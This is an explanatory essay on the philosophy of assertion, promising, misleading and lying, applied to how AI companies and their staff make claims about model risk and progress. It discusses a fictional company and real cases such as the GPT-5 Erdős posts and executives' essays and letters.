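# When AI companies assert, mislead or lie about risk and progress

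## What makes a speaker answerable for a claim?

AI companies make public statements about what a new model can do, how dangerous it might be, what precautions will come with it, and how soon to expect the next advance. Regulators, customers and journalists mostly have to take these statements on trust, since few of them can run the tests themselves. Philosophers of language have long studied what a person commits to when she states something as a fact, and some have extended this work to groups such as companies and governments. They start by observing that similar-looking sentences can commit a speaker in quite different ways.

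Suppose that a company, Larkfield, has trained a new AI model, and that over one week its press office publishes four sentences about it:

- "It cannot help build a weapon."
- "We plan as if it could."
- "We will not release it without safeguards."
- "We expect to finish safeguards by June."

Larkfield's statement about the model, "It cannot help build a weapon", is an assertion because the company says it explicitly, presents it as true and takes responsibility for its truth. If the model can help build a weapon, the assertion is defective, even if the company sincerely believed it. Larkfield has done something worse if it knew the model could help, or if nobody there had checked.

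"We plan as if it could" leaves open whether the model has the dangerous ability. Larkfield is stating a planning assumption, a proposition that a company says it is acting on without saying that it is true. If the model turns out to be harmless, Larkfield has still said nothing false. But it has claimed that its plans rest on this premise, and that claim is false if the security team carries on exactly as before. Larkfield could also be honest about its plans and still be unwise to base them on this premise.

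"We will not release it without safeguards", if Larkfield means it as a promise, concerns something that the company has to bring about. Marsili (2020), in *Lying, speech acts, and commitment*, puts the difference this way: a speaker who asserts is responsible for something being true, and a speaker who promises is responsible for making it true. A promise can therefore go wrong at two separate times. It is insincere on the day Larkfield gives it if the company already means to release the model regardless, and Larkfield breaks it later if the model goes out unprotected. On Marsili's account a promise also contains an assertion about the future, which is why an insincere promise can be a lie. A company that promises honestly in January and changes its mind in March has broken its word without having lied. (Whether a sentence of this kind in a company's policy really is a promise, or only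 a plan that the company may revise, is often open to dispute.)

That leaves "We expect to finish safeguards by June", which is a prediction. If June passes and the safeguards are not ready, the forecast was wrong, but Larkfield may have been truthful about what it expected. The sentence is defective if the engineers had already told management to count on September, or if there was no schedule behind it. Unlike a weather forecaster, a company controls much of the outcome it predicts, so listeners will tend to hear the date as partly a promise.

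### The duty to give reasons and the exposure to blame

A speaker who asserts something becomes answerable for it in two ways. Others can challenge her to give reasons for the claim, and they can blame her if it proves false. Philosophers call this assertoric commitment. *The definition of assertion* (Marsili 2024) separates the two parts more carefully than most earlier work did.

The older idea is that a speaker is answerable for a claim because making it exposes her to blame. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract, and wrote that it makes the speaker "liable to the penalties of the social law" if what she said is not true. These penalties are informal, mostly criticism and lost credibility, and they give speakers a reason to be careful.

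A speaker is answerable for an honest mistake too, although she may have an excuse. Marsili gives the example of a man in the Middle Ages who says that the Sun revolves around the Earth, as scholars then believed. Nobody should hold it against him, but he needs an excuse only because he is responsible for having made a false claim. Larkfield would be in the same position if it had run the best tests anyone knew of and they had missed the dangerous ability.

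The duty to give reasons limits which questions a speaker may dismiss. Almost anyone who says something can expect to be asked "What makes you think that?", even if she was only guessing. "Is that true?" and "Do you really know that?" are more demanding. If I guess that Luca kissed Mara last night, I can answer both by saying that I don't know and was only guessing. If I state it as a fact, I have to back the claim up, refer the questioner to whoever told me, or take it back.

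The same questions help identify which claims Larkfield is answerable for. If Larkfield says its model cannot help build a weapon and is asked whether that is true, it must provide evidence or retract the claim. If it says only that it plans as if the model could help, it may answer "We don't know" when asked whether the model can. But it may not give that answer when asked whether it really plans that way.

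A speaker can still have a duty to defend a claim when it would be inappropriate to challenge it. Nobody interrupts a eulogy to ask whether the speaker truly loved the dead woman, but Marsili counts "I loved Josie dearly" as a full assertion, because politeness only overrides the audience's right to challenge it. A company can make a similar case for withholding the details of its weapons tests, on the ground that they would help someone build a weapon. If the case is good, the company may withhold the details, but it is still committed to its claim.

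The two parts of commitment, having to defend a claim and being open to blame if it is false, can also occur separately. A student in a competitive debate has to defend her side against every objection, but nobody blames her if it turns out to be false. Marsili imagines the opposite case, in which someone at a staff dinner bets aloud that two absent colleagues are in bed together, though he never invited one of them and begged the other to stay late at the office. Because he only made a bet, he doesn't have to prove it, but colleagues who find out what he did can fairly criticise him.

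It isn't obvious that they would be criticising the dinner guest because his guess was false. Few people would mind an honest guess that turned out wrong, but they would mind the malice. In the 2020 article, Marsili held that a bare conjecture carries neither part of the commitment, and that still seems right for honest conjectures. But the dinner guest shows that a speaker can deserve criticism without asserting anything, if he chose his guess to plant a false idea.

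A speaker can commit herself to a claim without asserting it. Peter Pagin pointed out that someone could announce, "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed", and so accept all the blame and all the demands for reasons, without claiming that Socrates never existed. Similarly, a firm can agree to pay for any harm its product causes without saying that the product is harmless. Marsili largely accepts Pagin's point and defines assertion as uttering an expression with a certain content, thereby presenting that content as true, and thereby taking on the commitment. Because the speaker has to utter the content itself, the definition excludes anything she merely implies.

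A speaker who softens a claim with a word such as "apparently" is normally still answerable for it. On Marsili's account, the softening lowers the standard of evidence she has to meet and the severity of the blame she risks, but removes neither.

A speaker can be answerable for a claim even when nobody is likely to catch them out. A chef who spits in a customer's soup deserves blame even if he is sure that nobody will ever know. Marsili applies this to anonymous speakers on the internet, whom listeners are entitled to criticise even when they cannot find them. An AI company whose tests no outsider can repeat is in much the same situation. It remains answerable for saying that its model cannot help build a weapon, but if everyone knows that nobody could catch the error, the public loses one of its ordinary reasons for believing the claim.

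### Lying, misleading and bullshit

Lying is, roughly, asserting something one believes is false, though there is some disagreement about what this means for a group. Larkfield lies if it says that the model cannot help build a weapon but believes that the model probably can.

To mislead someone is to cause them to believe something false without asserting a falsehood. For example, if a company says of its AI model, "None of our testers has built a weapon with it," the statement is true but misleading if no tester has tried.

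The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Larkfield bullshits if its press office writes "It cannot help build a weapon" to reassure investors and nobody involved cares what the tests found.

### Belief and acceptance

People often act on assumptions they don't believe, so making a planning assumption need not be dishonest. A shooting instructor unloads a pistol, checks the chamber and believes, with good reason, that it is empty. She still never points it at anyone, because on the range she treats every pistol as loaded. When she later packs it for a flight, she declares it unloaded on the airline's form. She is honest and sensible in both situations.

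The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as roughly the attitude a person has when she takes something to be the case. The instructor accepts "this pistol is loaded" in the sense that she adopts it as a basis for reasoning and action, whether or not she believes it. L. J. Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) describes belief as something passive that comes over a person and acceptance as a policy she takes up.

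Belief comes in degrees, but a person either accepts a premise or doesn't. A person who accepts something, unlike one who only believes it, also has to accept whatever she can see follows from it. If Larkfield accepts that its model could help build a weapon, and sees that a thief's copy could then do the same, it has to plan against theft.

Above all, acceptance is voluntary. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* sets out the standard view that nobody can choose to believe something against the evidence because believing it would be useful or decent. A board of directors can vote to treat a model as dangerous, but the vote can't make its members believe that it is.

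Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant, as the instructor does on the range and at the airport. He also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence, and the instructor is doing neither.

Cohen asked whether listeners should presume that a statement expresses what the speaker believes or what the speaker accepts. The answer often makes little difference for an individual. But a company reaches its positions through meetings and votes, which produce acceptance much more readily than belief, so the answer can determine whether the public has learned what anyone at the company thinks is true.

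### Where AI companies make these statements

Safety frameworks and system cards come up often. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It defines levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has thresholds named "High" and "Critical". A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

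The documents fit together because the company tests a model, compares the results with its thresholds and applies the safeguards for the level the model has reached. If the tests are inconclusive, a company may announce that it is treating the model as if it had crossed a threshold, without saying that it has. In Larkfield's case, "It cannot help build a weapon" would probably appear in the system card and "We will not release it without safeguards" in the framework, while "We plan as if it could" might appear in either.

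### The company or its staff

So far this report has treated Larkfield as a single speaker. But an employee typed the four sentences, others ran the tests and an executive approved the release. If "It cannot help build a weapon" proves false, the question is who should bear the blame. This question is central to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's book on the beliefs and statements of groups. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) discusses two of her cases, in which companies answered it in opposite ways.

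Volkswagen deceived regulators about its cars' emissions between 2008 and 2015, then blamed "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which sold chips to the US Defense Department without testing them properly, took complete responsibility as a company and denied that any individual employee deserved blame. Blaming a few individuals or the company as a whole might be fair in a particular case, but Hyska, like Lackey, is troubled that the accused party gets to choose whichever suits it.

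The duty to give reasons is harder to meet if only individuals are answerable. Larkfield's press officer can apologise for a false sentence, but she probably can't explain how the company knows that the model is safe. The test records belong to the company, and the people who understand them may have left. The person open to blame would often not be someone able to give reasons, and a challenger could ask one employee after another without getting an answer, whereas the company can at least open its files.

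Hyska points out that if groups cannot believe or assert anything, they can never lie and so can never be responsible for lying. Lackey rejects that conclusion, and treats speaking and believing differently. Her reason, according to Dunn's review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, is that a person can authorise someone else to speak for her but not to believe for her. A group can therefore assert something that none of its members has asserted. If Larkfield has authorised its press office to speak about the model, then "It cannot help build a weapon" is Larkfield's claim, even if the engineer who ran the tests would never have put it that way.

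## When does a company, and not just an employee, make a claim?

An authorised press office makes claims for the whole company. An engineer who tells a friend over dinner that Larkfield's model can't help build a weapon speaks only for herself, even if she ran the tests. Many statements fall between these cases, because researchers and executives at AI companies announce results and argue about risk on their own social media accounts. Philosophers have offered several accounts of when a claim belongs to a group.

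### Claims that no member has made

On the simplest account, which philosophers call deflationary, a group asserts something when some of its members assert it, and we only have to specify which members count. If this were right, understanding how a person makes a claim would be enough to understand how a company does.

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, argues that a company can assert something that none of its members has asserted or even considered. In Lackey's example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesman and tells him that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, a reporter asks him whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at Philip Morris has ever heard of. He says it does not, and his answer counts as an assertion by Philip Morris.

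Lackey argues that a spokesman asserts nothing himself when he speaks for a group, so the company's claim does not come down to his. We expect a person who asserts something to have grounds for it, and usually to believe it, but we expect neither of a spokesman. A head of department who passes on her colleagues' hiring plans has done her job if she reports their view accurately, whatever she thinks of it. Anyone who wants reasons must ask the department, and she may have to ask it too before she can answer an objection.

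Larkfield's press officer, likewise, doesn't need to understand the weapons tests. But if she knows that they went badly, people can blame her for helping to spread the claim, even if it is the company's. Garcia-Godinez (2026) proposes dividing responsibility between proxies and those they act for according to what each intentionally takes part in.

Ball's *Critical Notice* disputes much of Lackey's later book but accepts her view that a group can assert something through a person who doesn't belong to it. Lackey also holds that a group can't believe something unless some of its members do, and Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Groups can speak*, argues that these two views are inconsistent.

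### Where a spokesperson's authority comes from

Lackey uses the term "coordinated assertion" for collective assertion, in which all the members of a group act together to convey something. For example, members of a tour group stranded on a desert island might work together to spell out a call for help in the sand. She calls proxy assertion "authority-based assertion" and thinks it is far more common. It requires that the claim fall within a subject on which the spokesperson has authority to speak for the group, that the spokesperson reasonably intend to convey it, and that the spokesperson be acting as the group's representative at the time. A Philip Morris spokesman who tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored evidence about smoking might have the authority to say so publicly, but he doesn't meet the third condition because he is speaking as her husband.

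Authority to speak for a group can come from a vote, a contract or a job description, but it can also develop without anyone granting it. Lackey imagines protesters outside a dean's office. On the first day one of them, Mary, tells reporters what the group objects to, and she is only giving her own account of its views. If she keeps doing this and none of the others complain, at some point she is speaking for them. An AI researcher with a large following could come to speak for an employer in the same way.

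Lackey also distinguishes rogue spokespersons from bad ones. A rogue lacks the authority to speak for the company, or isn't using it when he speaks, like a whistleblower who takes the podium to expose his employer. The company can disavow what he says. A bad spokesperson has the authority but gets the company's view wrong, perhaps because she wasn't listening at the board meeting. In that case the company has made the claim and must retract it, even though the same words from a rogue would not have been the company's claim.

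In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig gives the audience a larger part. He compares a spokesperson's role to a twenty-dollar bill, which works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. On his view, listeners have to understand how spokespersons work and know that this person is one. Lackey objects that if a police chief appointed a woman to speak for his department in a town so sexist that everyone ignored her, she would still speak for the department. Ludwig replies that the community that matters is the much larger one that upholds the legal system under which the chief makes appointments, just as laws remain laws when some people ignore them.

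For an established company, the two views will usually agree on who has authority, but they can disagree about secret limits. Suppose Larkfield has privately told its press officer never to discuss weapons, and she discusses them with journalists anyway. By Lackey's test she is a rogue, because the subject lies outside her authority. But the journalists had no way to know that, and Larkfield had chosen her to speak to them. If authority depends partly on an arrangement that the audience shares, the company can't easily excuse itself by citing a rule it never announced. That seems the better result, and the legal doctrine of apparent authority leads to much the same one.

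Ludwig explores what it means for a group to assert something if a group is not an agent at all. He proposes that the members commit themselves to treating the claim as a fixed point in their planning, and that the group is sincere if they really are committed to this, even if none of them believes the claim. He imagines a chess club that will meet at the library if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A different third of the members rejects each condition, so each one passes by two to one. The club announces that the library satisfies all three, although no member thinks so. On Ludwig's account, this announcement is sincere.

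This may be harmless in a chess club. But Larkfield's safety committee could vote in the same pattern on whether the tests were sound, whether the results were reassuring and whether the safeguards work. It could then announce that the model meets every condition for release, even though each member thinks it fails one. A customer who learned about the votes would rightly feel deceived. Ludwig's account also barely distinguishes stating that a model is safe from announcing a plan to proceed as if it were, and the difference matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to trust the model.

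### What a group states and what it implies

Tollefsen (2019), in *Can Groups Assert That P?*, asks who is acting when an institution issues a statement. According to Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Tollefsen proposes that a group asserts a claim only if it is committed to the claim's truth. She means commitment in Robert Brandom's sense, which covers only the duty to give reasons. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, finds Brandom's approach more defensible than Peirce's, which rests on liability to penalties. *Group speakers* (2019) makes a related proposal that someone is the speaker behind a statement because of her responsibilities, and that intending to communicate it isn't enough.

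Tollefsen's earlier account, from 2009, required that the group not object to the spokesperson speaking on its behalf. Lackey pointed out that Philip Morris could then escape responsibility for having called smoking safe by objecting afterwards. An account based on commitment avoids this problem, because a company can retract a claim but can't undo having made it.

Marsili thinks that Tollefsen's condition is right but incomplete, because it states only what a group needs in order to assert something and leaves out exposure to blame. He extends his own definition of individual assertion to groups instead. On his account, a group makes a proxy assertion when a spokesperson:

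- utters an expression with a certain content and thereby presents it as true, as an individual must. If Larkfield's press officer reads out an imaginary accident at a safety briefing, nobody can accuse the company of reporting a real one.
- thereby takes on the commitment to that content on the group's behalf. If she adds that she would let her own children use the model, the commitment is hers.
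- has the authority to take on that commitment for the group, and does so by virtue of that authority. An intern who has guessed the password to the company's account lacks the authority. The press officer has it, but she isn't using it when she chats to the other guests at a wedding.

In a collective assertion, the members of a group coordinate their individual acts so that together they intentionally say something, present it as true and commit themselves to it. Two scientists do this when they write an article together.

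Marsili drops Lackey's requirement that the claim fall within a particular subject, because a list of subjects can't capture every limit on a speaker's authority. A company's lawyer might have authority to speak for it only at weekends, when the usual team is away, or on any subject as long as she doesn't contradict its earlier statements. Marsili therefore asks only whether she had the authority to make that claim on that occasion.

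Marsili's main objection is that Lackey's definition counts everything a group means to convey as an assertion. He imagines a company, Nicotella, that is about to launch an e-cigarette when an internal review finds that the battery can explode if it overheats. The board hides the evidence and tells the marketing staff to make claims only about the smoke. Nicotella then truthfully advertises that the smoke is safe. The board intends customers to conclude that the device is safe too, so by Lackey's definition Nicotella has asserted that it is. Marsili thinks that Nicotella has only implied this, and so has misled its customers and put their lives at risk but has not lied to them.

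He makes a similar point with another imaginary company, Beautella, which prints advice on its conditioner bottles to use the conditioner with Beautella's own shampoo. The executives know this brings no advantage, and some of their studies even found that other companies' shampoos give better results. The advice implies something false, but Beautella has asserted nothing, because advising someone is not asserting. Orders, hypotheses and assumptions also convey something, and by Lackey's definition they would all be assertions too. It would then be hard to distinguish "We plan as if it could help build a weapon" from "It could help build a weapon".

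Marsili points out that Lackey means the "communicable content" of what the spokesperson says to cover non-literal content, so her definition doesn't exclude implications. But Lackey has some defences. She uses "assertion" and "testimony" interchangeably, and a witness can plausibly testify to something by implying it. Marsili agrees that her definition may work for testimony. Her definition of group lying, which Ball quotes, also requires the group to *state* the falsehood. If stating means saying outright, Nicotella has not lied on Lackey's view either. But then Lackey needs a narrower notion than the one she defined as assertion, which is what Marsili was arguing.

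This is partly a dispute about a word, and it makes no difference to a customer with burned hands, but it does affect what people can demand of the company. If a regulator asks Nicotella to back up its claims, Nicotella can hand over its studies of the smoke, and it will have justified everything it asserted. Marsili's definition is a good guide to which claims a company has to defend, but the worst thing a company has done may be to imply something it didn't assert.

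### Which statements commit an AI company

A company is most clearly the speaker when it publishes an unsigned post on its website. Marsili uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person who physically produces an utterance, the author who chooses the words and the principal who is responsible for the result. The company is the only principal of an unsigned post. If a junior employee wrote it and nobody senior read it properly, the company was careless, but it still made the claim.

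A system card usually has many authors, which is a problem for Lackey's account. She says that a research team asserts a sentence together if its members compose it together, but that if each member writes a separate part, the article is only a collection of individual assertions. By that test, much of a system card would belong to the engineers who wrote each part. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, argues that some claims by research groups don't fit the usual division into coordinated assertions and assertions by spokespersons. He proposes testing all of them by whether the speaker or speakers exercised the authority to assert on the group's behalf. Ball also doubts that there are two kinds of group assertion, since he thinks they differ only in how the group gets its words out. A single test suits a system card better, because the company decides to publish the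 card under its own name and is answerable for the contents however its staff divided up the writing.

It isn't always obvious what those contents are. If Larkfield's card reports that an outside laboratory tested the model and found no danger, Larkfield has asserted that the laboratory found this. Whether it also vouches for the finding depends on how it presents it. Machine-written text raises a different problem. Lackey considers an automated system that combines three committee members' submissions and issues a report none of them has seen. She says the committee hasn't asserted the result, because nobody intended to convey it. Larkfield would have a weaker excuse if it let its model draft a chapter of the system card and published it unread, because somebody there decided to publish the chapter as Larkfield's.

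A press officer's email to a reporter often resembles the story of disease X. If the reporter asks about a type of weapon that the testers never considered, and she replies that the model can't help with it either, Larkfield has made a claim it has no basis for. The company is committed to the substance of her reply more than to her phrasing. Ludwig discusses an interview in which Marie Harf of the US State Department said she thought there were "a few stages" in defeating the Islamic State. A reporter could fairly write that the administration claimed to have a plan in stages, but not that it made a claim about what Harf thought.

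Chief executives have authority to speak for the company on almost everything, so whether a particular statement counts as the company's depends on whether they were using that authority when they made it. When other executives post from personal accounts, it may be unclear whether they had that authority at all.

### The Erdős posts

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported on X that he and a colleague had used GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, to find solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice-president who led its science programme, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

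Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI who had also promoted the result, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions already in the literature.

Weil's statement was false, because he said outright that the problems had been unsolved. Sellke's was true, but many readers would have taken "found solutions" to mean that GPT-5 had worked them out itself. In that respect his wording resembled Nicotella's advertisement, though there is no sign that he meant to mislead.

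Whether OpenAI made Weil's claim is less clear. He posted from his own account and may not have cleared the wording with anyone, but spokespersons often improvise, so that doesn't settle it. If his job included telling the public what OpenAI's models had done for science, then he was a bad spokesperson, in Lackey's sense, and the claim was OpenAI's. If it didn't, the claim was his alone, although OpenAI would have had to correct it before long. Ludwig suggests that when a principal knows what someone has said on its behalf and has had a chance to disavow it, silence will often amount to endorsement.

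The case for holding OpenAI answerable seems stronger. Weil was writing about his employer's product in the field he ran there, and his position gave readers reason to believe him. The people at OpenAI who had made the claim also withdrew it as a mistake, as one would a bad spokesperson's claim. Weil can be answerable too, because nothing in Marsili's definition prevents a speaker from committing both himself and his company in the same sentence.

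Many employees try to prevent this by writing "views my own" in their profiles. In Marsili's terms, they are telling readers that they are not using any authority to speak for the company. The disclaimer works well enough when a researcher criticises a new law or a rival's paper, since she could hold those opinions wherever she worked. It is much less convincing when she announces what her employer's unreleased model can do, because she knows that only through her job. If Larkfield routinely treats her announcements as company news, she may acquire the authority to speak for it in the way that Mary did, even if her profile carries the disclaimer.

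Ludwig describes how a spokesperson can exploit the ambiguity. An interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders whether President Trump didn't believe Barack Obama's denial that he had ordered wiretaps. She said she wasn't "buying" the denial, then added that she couldn't speak for the president on the matter. Viewers would assume they had heard the administration's view, and the administration could later say they hadn't.

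An employee who writes "views my own" also takes on a duty to believe what she says and have evidence for it, unlike a press officer who passes on the company's position.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They signed as individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter separately.

A letter signed by a company's staff is not the company's statement unless the company endorses it, however many people sign. Even if everyone at OpenAI had signed, OpenAI would not have asserted anything, because none of them was using authority to speak for it. On Marsili's definition, the signatories may have made a collective assertion, since each signed knowing that the others were doing the same, and together they took responsibility for the text. It would also be reasonable to say that 1,100 people each asserted the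 same thing. Either way, the public learned a lot about staff opinion from the number of signatures, but the signatures did not commit any employer to what the letter said.

The endorsements did commit the companies, though it is less clear to what. Ludwig argues that a principal can endorse something its spokesperson had no authority to say, and will then stand behind it as if it had specifically intended it, though this doesn't change what happened before the endorsement. The signatories were not spokespersons, but endorsing their letter plausibly has a similar effect from the date of the endorsement. Open letters tend to mix factual claims with requests, and an organisation can support the requests without vouching for every claim. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI or Anthropic to a particular factual claim in the letter should therefore start with the wording of its endorsement. If a company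 endorsed the whole letter without reservation, it is fair to ask for its evidence.

### Amodei's essay and other chief executives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step on its own.

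The essay has one author, but not everything in it has the same speaker. Amodei can argue in his own name that the industry should coordinate or that governments should cooperate, and Anthropic couldn't deliver either of those by itself. The company can let evaluators in, however, and its chief executive has the authority to say that it will. On Marsili's definition that commitment is Anthropic's, and it would be no defence to say later that the essay was a personal one. (Whether it is a binding promise is a further question.)

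It is harder to say whether Amodei's factual claims are also Anthropic's. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". An outside commentator could have written that as an opinion, but Amodei knows from his job what is happening at Anthropic, which is part of the industry. If this were not happening at Anthropic at all, people would rightly expect the company to explain itself. They could not expect it to produce evidence about its competitors in the same way, so it makes more sense to ask Amodei for his grounds for that part of the claim.

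Two other chief executives responded, but they committed their companies to very different degrees. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", which expresses an opinion but doesn't commit his company to giving evaluators access.

Executives also give personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe. At an event in September 2025, for example, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent. People can ask how he arrived at that number, and they can criticise him if he didn't mean it, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic has asserted it. He was reporting his own degree of confidence. The public can't learn from his estimate what probability the company would give, just as they couldn't learn from Harf's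 "I think" what the administration thought. The estimate also wouldn't conflict with a system card that rated the danger from one particular model as low, because he was talking about AI in general.

Even so, because its chief executive has estimated the chance of a catastrophe, Anthropic can't plausibly claim that nobody there had considered the possibility, and journalists can reasonably ask whether the company plans on the basis of that estimate or a different one.

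## When is a company's false statement a lie?

Suppose it turns out that Larkfield's model can help build a weapon. The press office denied this with the company's authority, so Larkfield made a false claim and is answerable for it. Whether Larkfield also lied depends on what the company took to be true at the time, and perhaps on what it wanted its readers to think.

Marsili begins with a schema that carries the usual definition of lying over from individuals to groups. A group lies if:

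- it asserts something;
- it believes that what it asserts is false;
- it intends to deceive its audience about it.

Lackey's definition is much the same, except that she asks only that the group intend "to be deceptive", which is easier to satisfy.

Under the schema, a company can lie by making a true claim. If Larkfield's managers had believed that the model could help and had told the press office to deny it, Larkfield would have lied even if the model was harmless. Many people seem to judge individuals the same way. In one experiment, nearly 80 per cent of participants called a true statement a lie when the speaker made it dishonestly, and only 10 per cent called a false statement a lie when the speaker made it honestly. Some philosophers still think that a lie has to be false. Under the schema, an accuser who has shown that a company's claim was false still has to show that the company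 made it dishonestly, which is most of the case.

### What a company believes

The simplest view, which philosophers call summative, is that a company believes whatever all or nearly all of its members believe. This may work for a firm with three partners. But Larkfield's accountants and recruiters have probably never thought about the weapons tests, so on this view the company would have no belief about the tests and couldn't lie about them, whatever its managers knew.

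The summative view can also credit a group with too many beliefs. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, imagines a small stationery firm in which everybody thinks that Michaela Coel is one of the most talented young screenwriters around. It would be strange to say that the firm believes this, since nobody there holds the opinion in their role at the firm. (Lackey accepts that such a firm has the belief, but considers it unimportant.)

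Margaret Gilbert's influential alternative is that a group's members create its belief by openly committing to let a view stand as the group's. Philosophers call this and similar theories joint acceptance accounts. In a company, only the operative members, those with authority to decide the matter, have to take part.

Lackey explains the appeal of joint acceptance in *Group belief*, an Oxford University Press article for general readers. After hours of discussion, the members of a philosophy department agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified of the remaining applicants to their graduate programme. None of them believes it, and each privately thinks only that she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. But the department goes on to say that she is the most qualified, defends the choice to administrators and tries hard to recruit her. According to those who favour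 joint acceptance, the natural explanation is that the department believes she is the most qualified.

This account defines group belief as joint acceptance. Acceptance is voluntary, and Lackey's main objection, which she considers decisive, is that a company could exploit this. In her slightly fictionalised story about Philip Morris, all the directors believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. The company puts this in all its advertising and defends it against critics. On the joint acceptance account, the directors' agreement makes it the company's belief, so Philip Morris isn't lying. If she is right about what the account implies, then on that account Larkfield's board could protect itself from any charge of lying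 by voting, before each press release, that the company believed it.

In the online discussion of a 2020 symposium, Lackey and Bright's *Group Belief*, Bill Wringe defended the joint acceptance view by suggesting that joint acceptance might amount to belief only if the group doesn't also behave in ways that make sense only if it believes the opposite. A tobacco company that seeks out evidence to confuse the issue and lobbies doctors is behaving as if it knows that smoking is harmful. Lackey replied that really good liars behave just as believers do, and that sincere believers sometimes behave in ways that don't fit their beliefs. She believes that scuba diving is safe and lets her daughter take lessons, but she is sometimes too frightened to dive herself.

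A company's conduct may be even weaker evidence of what it believes when the question is whether its AI model is dangerous. Larkfield might keep its model under heavy guard while sincerely believing it harmless, just as the shooting instructor never points a pistol at anyone, even when she believes it is empty. We would expect heavy security both from a liar who knows the model is dangerous and from an honest company that is being careful.

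Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts the consequence that Lackey finds unacceptable, which is that Philip Morris doesn't lie in her story. He argues that we blame the company because it deliberately formed a belief in an improper way. What it did wrong depends on whether the company itself has the scientific evidence or only its directors do. If the company has it, its belief contradicts its own evidence, and we are entitled to expect better of anyone whose word we rely on.

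But the board might also have agreed that there were no relevant studies, or that the studies were unreliable. Schwengerer thinks it's possible that the directors would then have the evidence and the company wouldn't. The company's beliefs would fit its evidence, but it would lack evidence that it ought to have. It would be like a physicist who protects his pet theory by avoiding any talk or article that might refute it. We expect a tobacco company to know whether its products are safe, particularly when its directors do.

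Schwengerer's view still allows groups to lie. If the board had agreed that smoking was dangerous and then announced that it was safe, that would be a lie. But the directors of two tobacco companies could know the same facts and publish the same advertisement for the same reason, with only one board first adopting the advertisement's claim as its company's position. It is hard to see why only the other board should be guilty of lying. Criticising the company for handling evidence badly also seems to miss the point, because its directors understood the evidence and decided to sell cigarettes anyway.

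A defender could instead tighten the account by counting a joint commitment as a belief only if the members think they reached it in a way likely to lead to the truth. The tobacco directors knew that voting for the profitable answer wouldn't tell them whether smoking causes cancer, so Philip Morris would not believe that smoking is safe. This is an improvement, but the directors haven't jointly accepted that smoking is dangerous either. The company would then have no belief on the matter, so it couldn't be lying under the schema, which requires a liar to believe its claim is false.

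Lackey extends her argument to accounts on which a group's beliefs come from votes on separate premises, as in the chess club's decision about the library. She thinks a board could keep changing its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that a group may not be free to change the rule. It might have adopted the rule because it sincerely thought it reliable, and have written it into its charter. As long as the members then vote according to what they really believe, nobody can engineer the result. Dunn seems right that Lackey's argument doesn't defeat every such account. But if Larkfield's safety committee voted like the chess club, an account of this kind would still credit it with a belief that none of its members held.

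On Lackey's own account, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, taken together, are not substantially incoherent. The second condition is meant for cases like one in which every member of a department thinks a certain candidate is the best one to hire. Half of them want the department to thrive and think she is an excellent scholar, while the other half want to destroy it and think she is a terrible one. It would be unclear whether a glowing reference supported or undermined the department's view of her.

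Dunn doubts that this condition solves the problem. He describes a group of security advisers who all think a foreign country is stable, some mainly because its economy is healthy and others mainly because its politics are calm. Their reasons are compatible, so on Lackey's account the group believes the country is stable. But if the economy collapses, it is again unclear whether the group's belief has lost its support.

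Larkfield could easily get into the same position. Half of its experts might think the model can't help build a weapon because it doesn't know enough chemistry, and half because it refuses such requests. If a user found a way around the refusals, only the second group would lose their reason for the claim. It would then be hard to say whether the company still believed what was on its website.

Even so, Lackey's account suits the question of lying better than the others, because a company's directors can't change their minds by passing a resolution. If they all believe the product is dangerous, so does the company, whatever the minutes record. Much then depends on whose beliefs count towards the company's.

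### Whether a liar has to deceive anyone

Marsili argues that someone can lie without intending to deceive. He imagines a robber, Pete, whom a security camera has unmistakably recorded at the scene. Pete knows that nobody will believe him if he denies being there, but under an odd local law, a judge will set a lower bail if he does. He plans to skip bail, so he denies it. Pete isn't trying to fool anyone, but he still seems to be lying.

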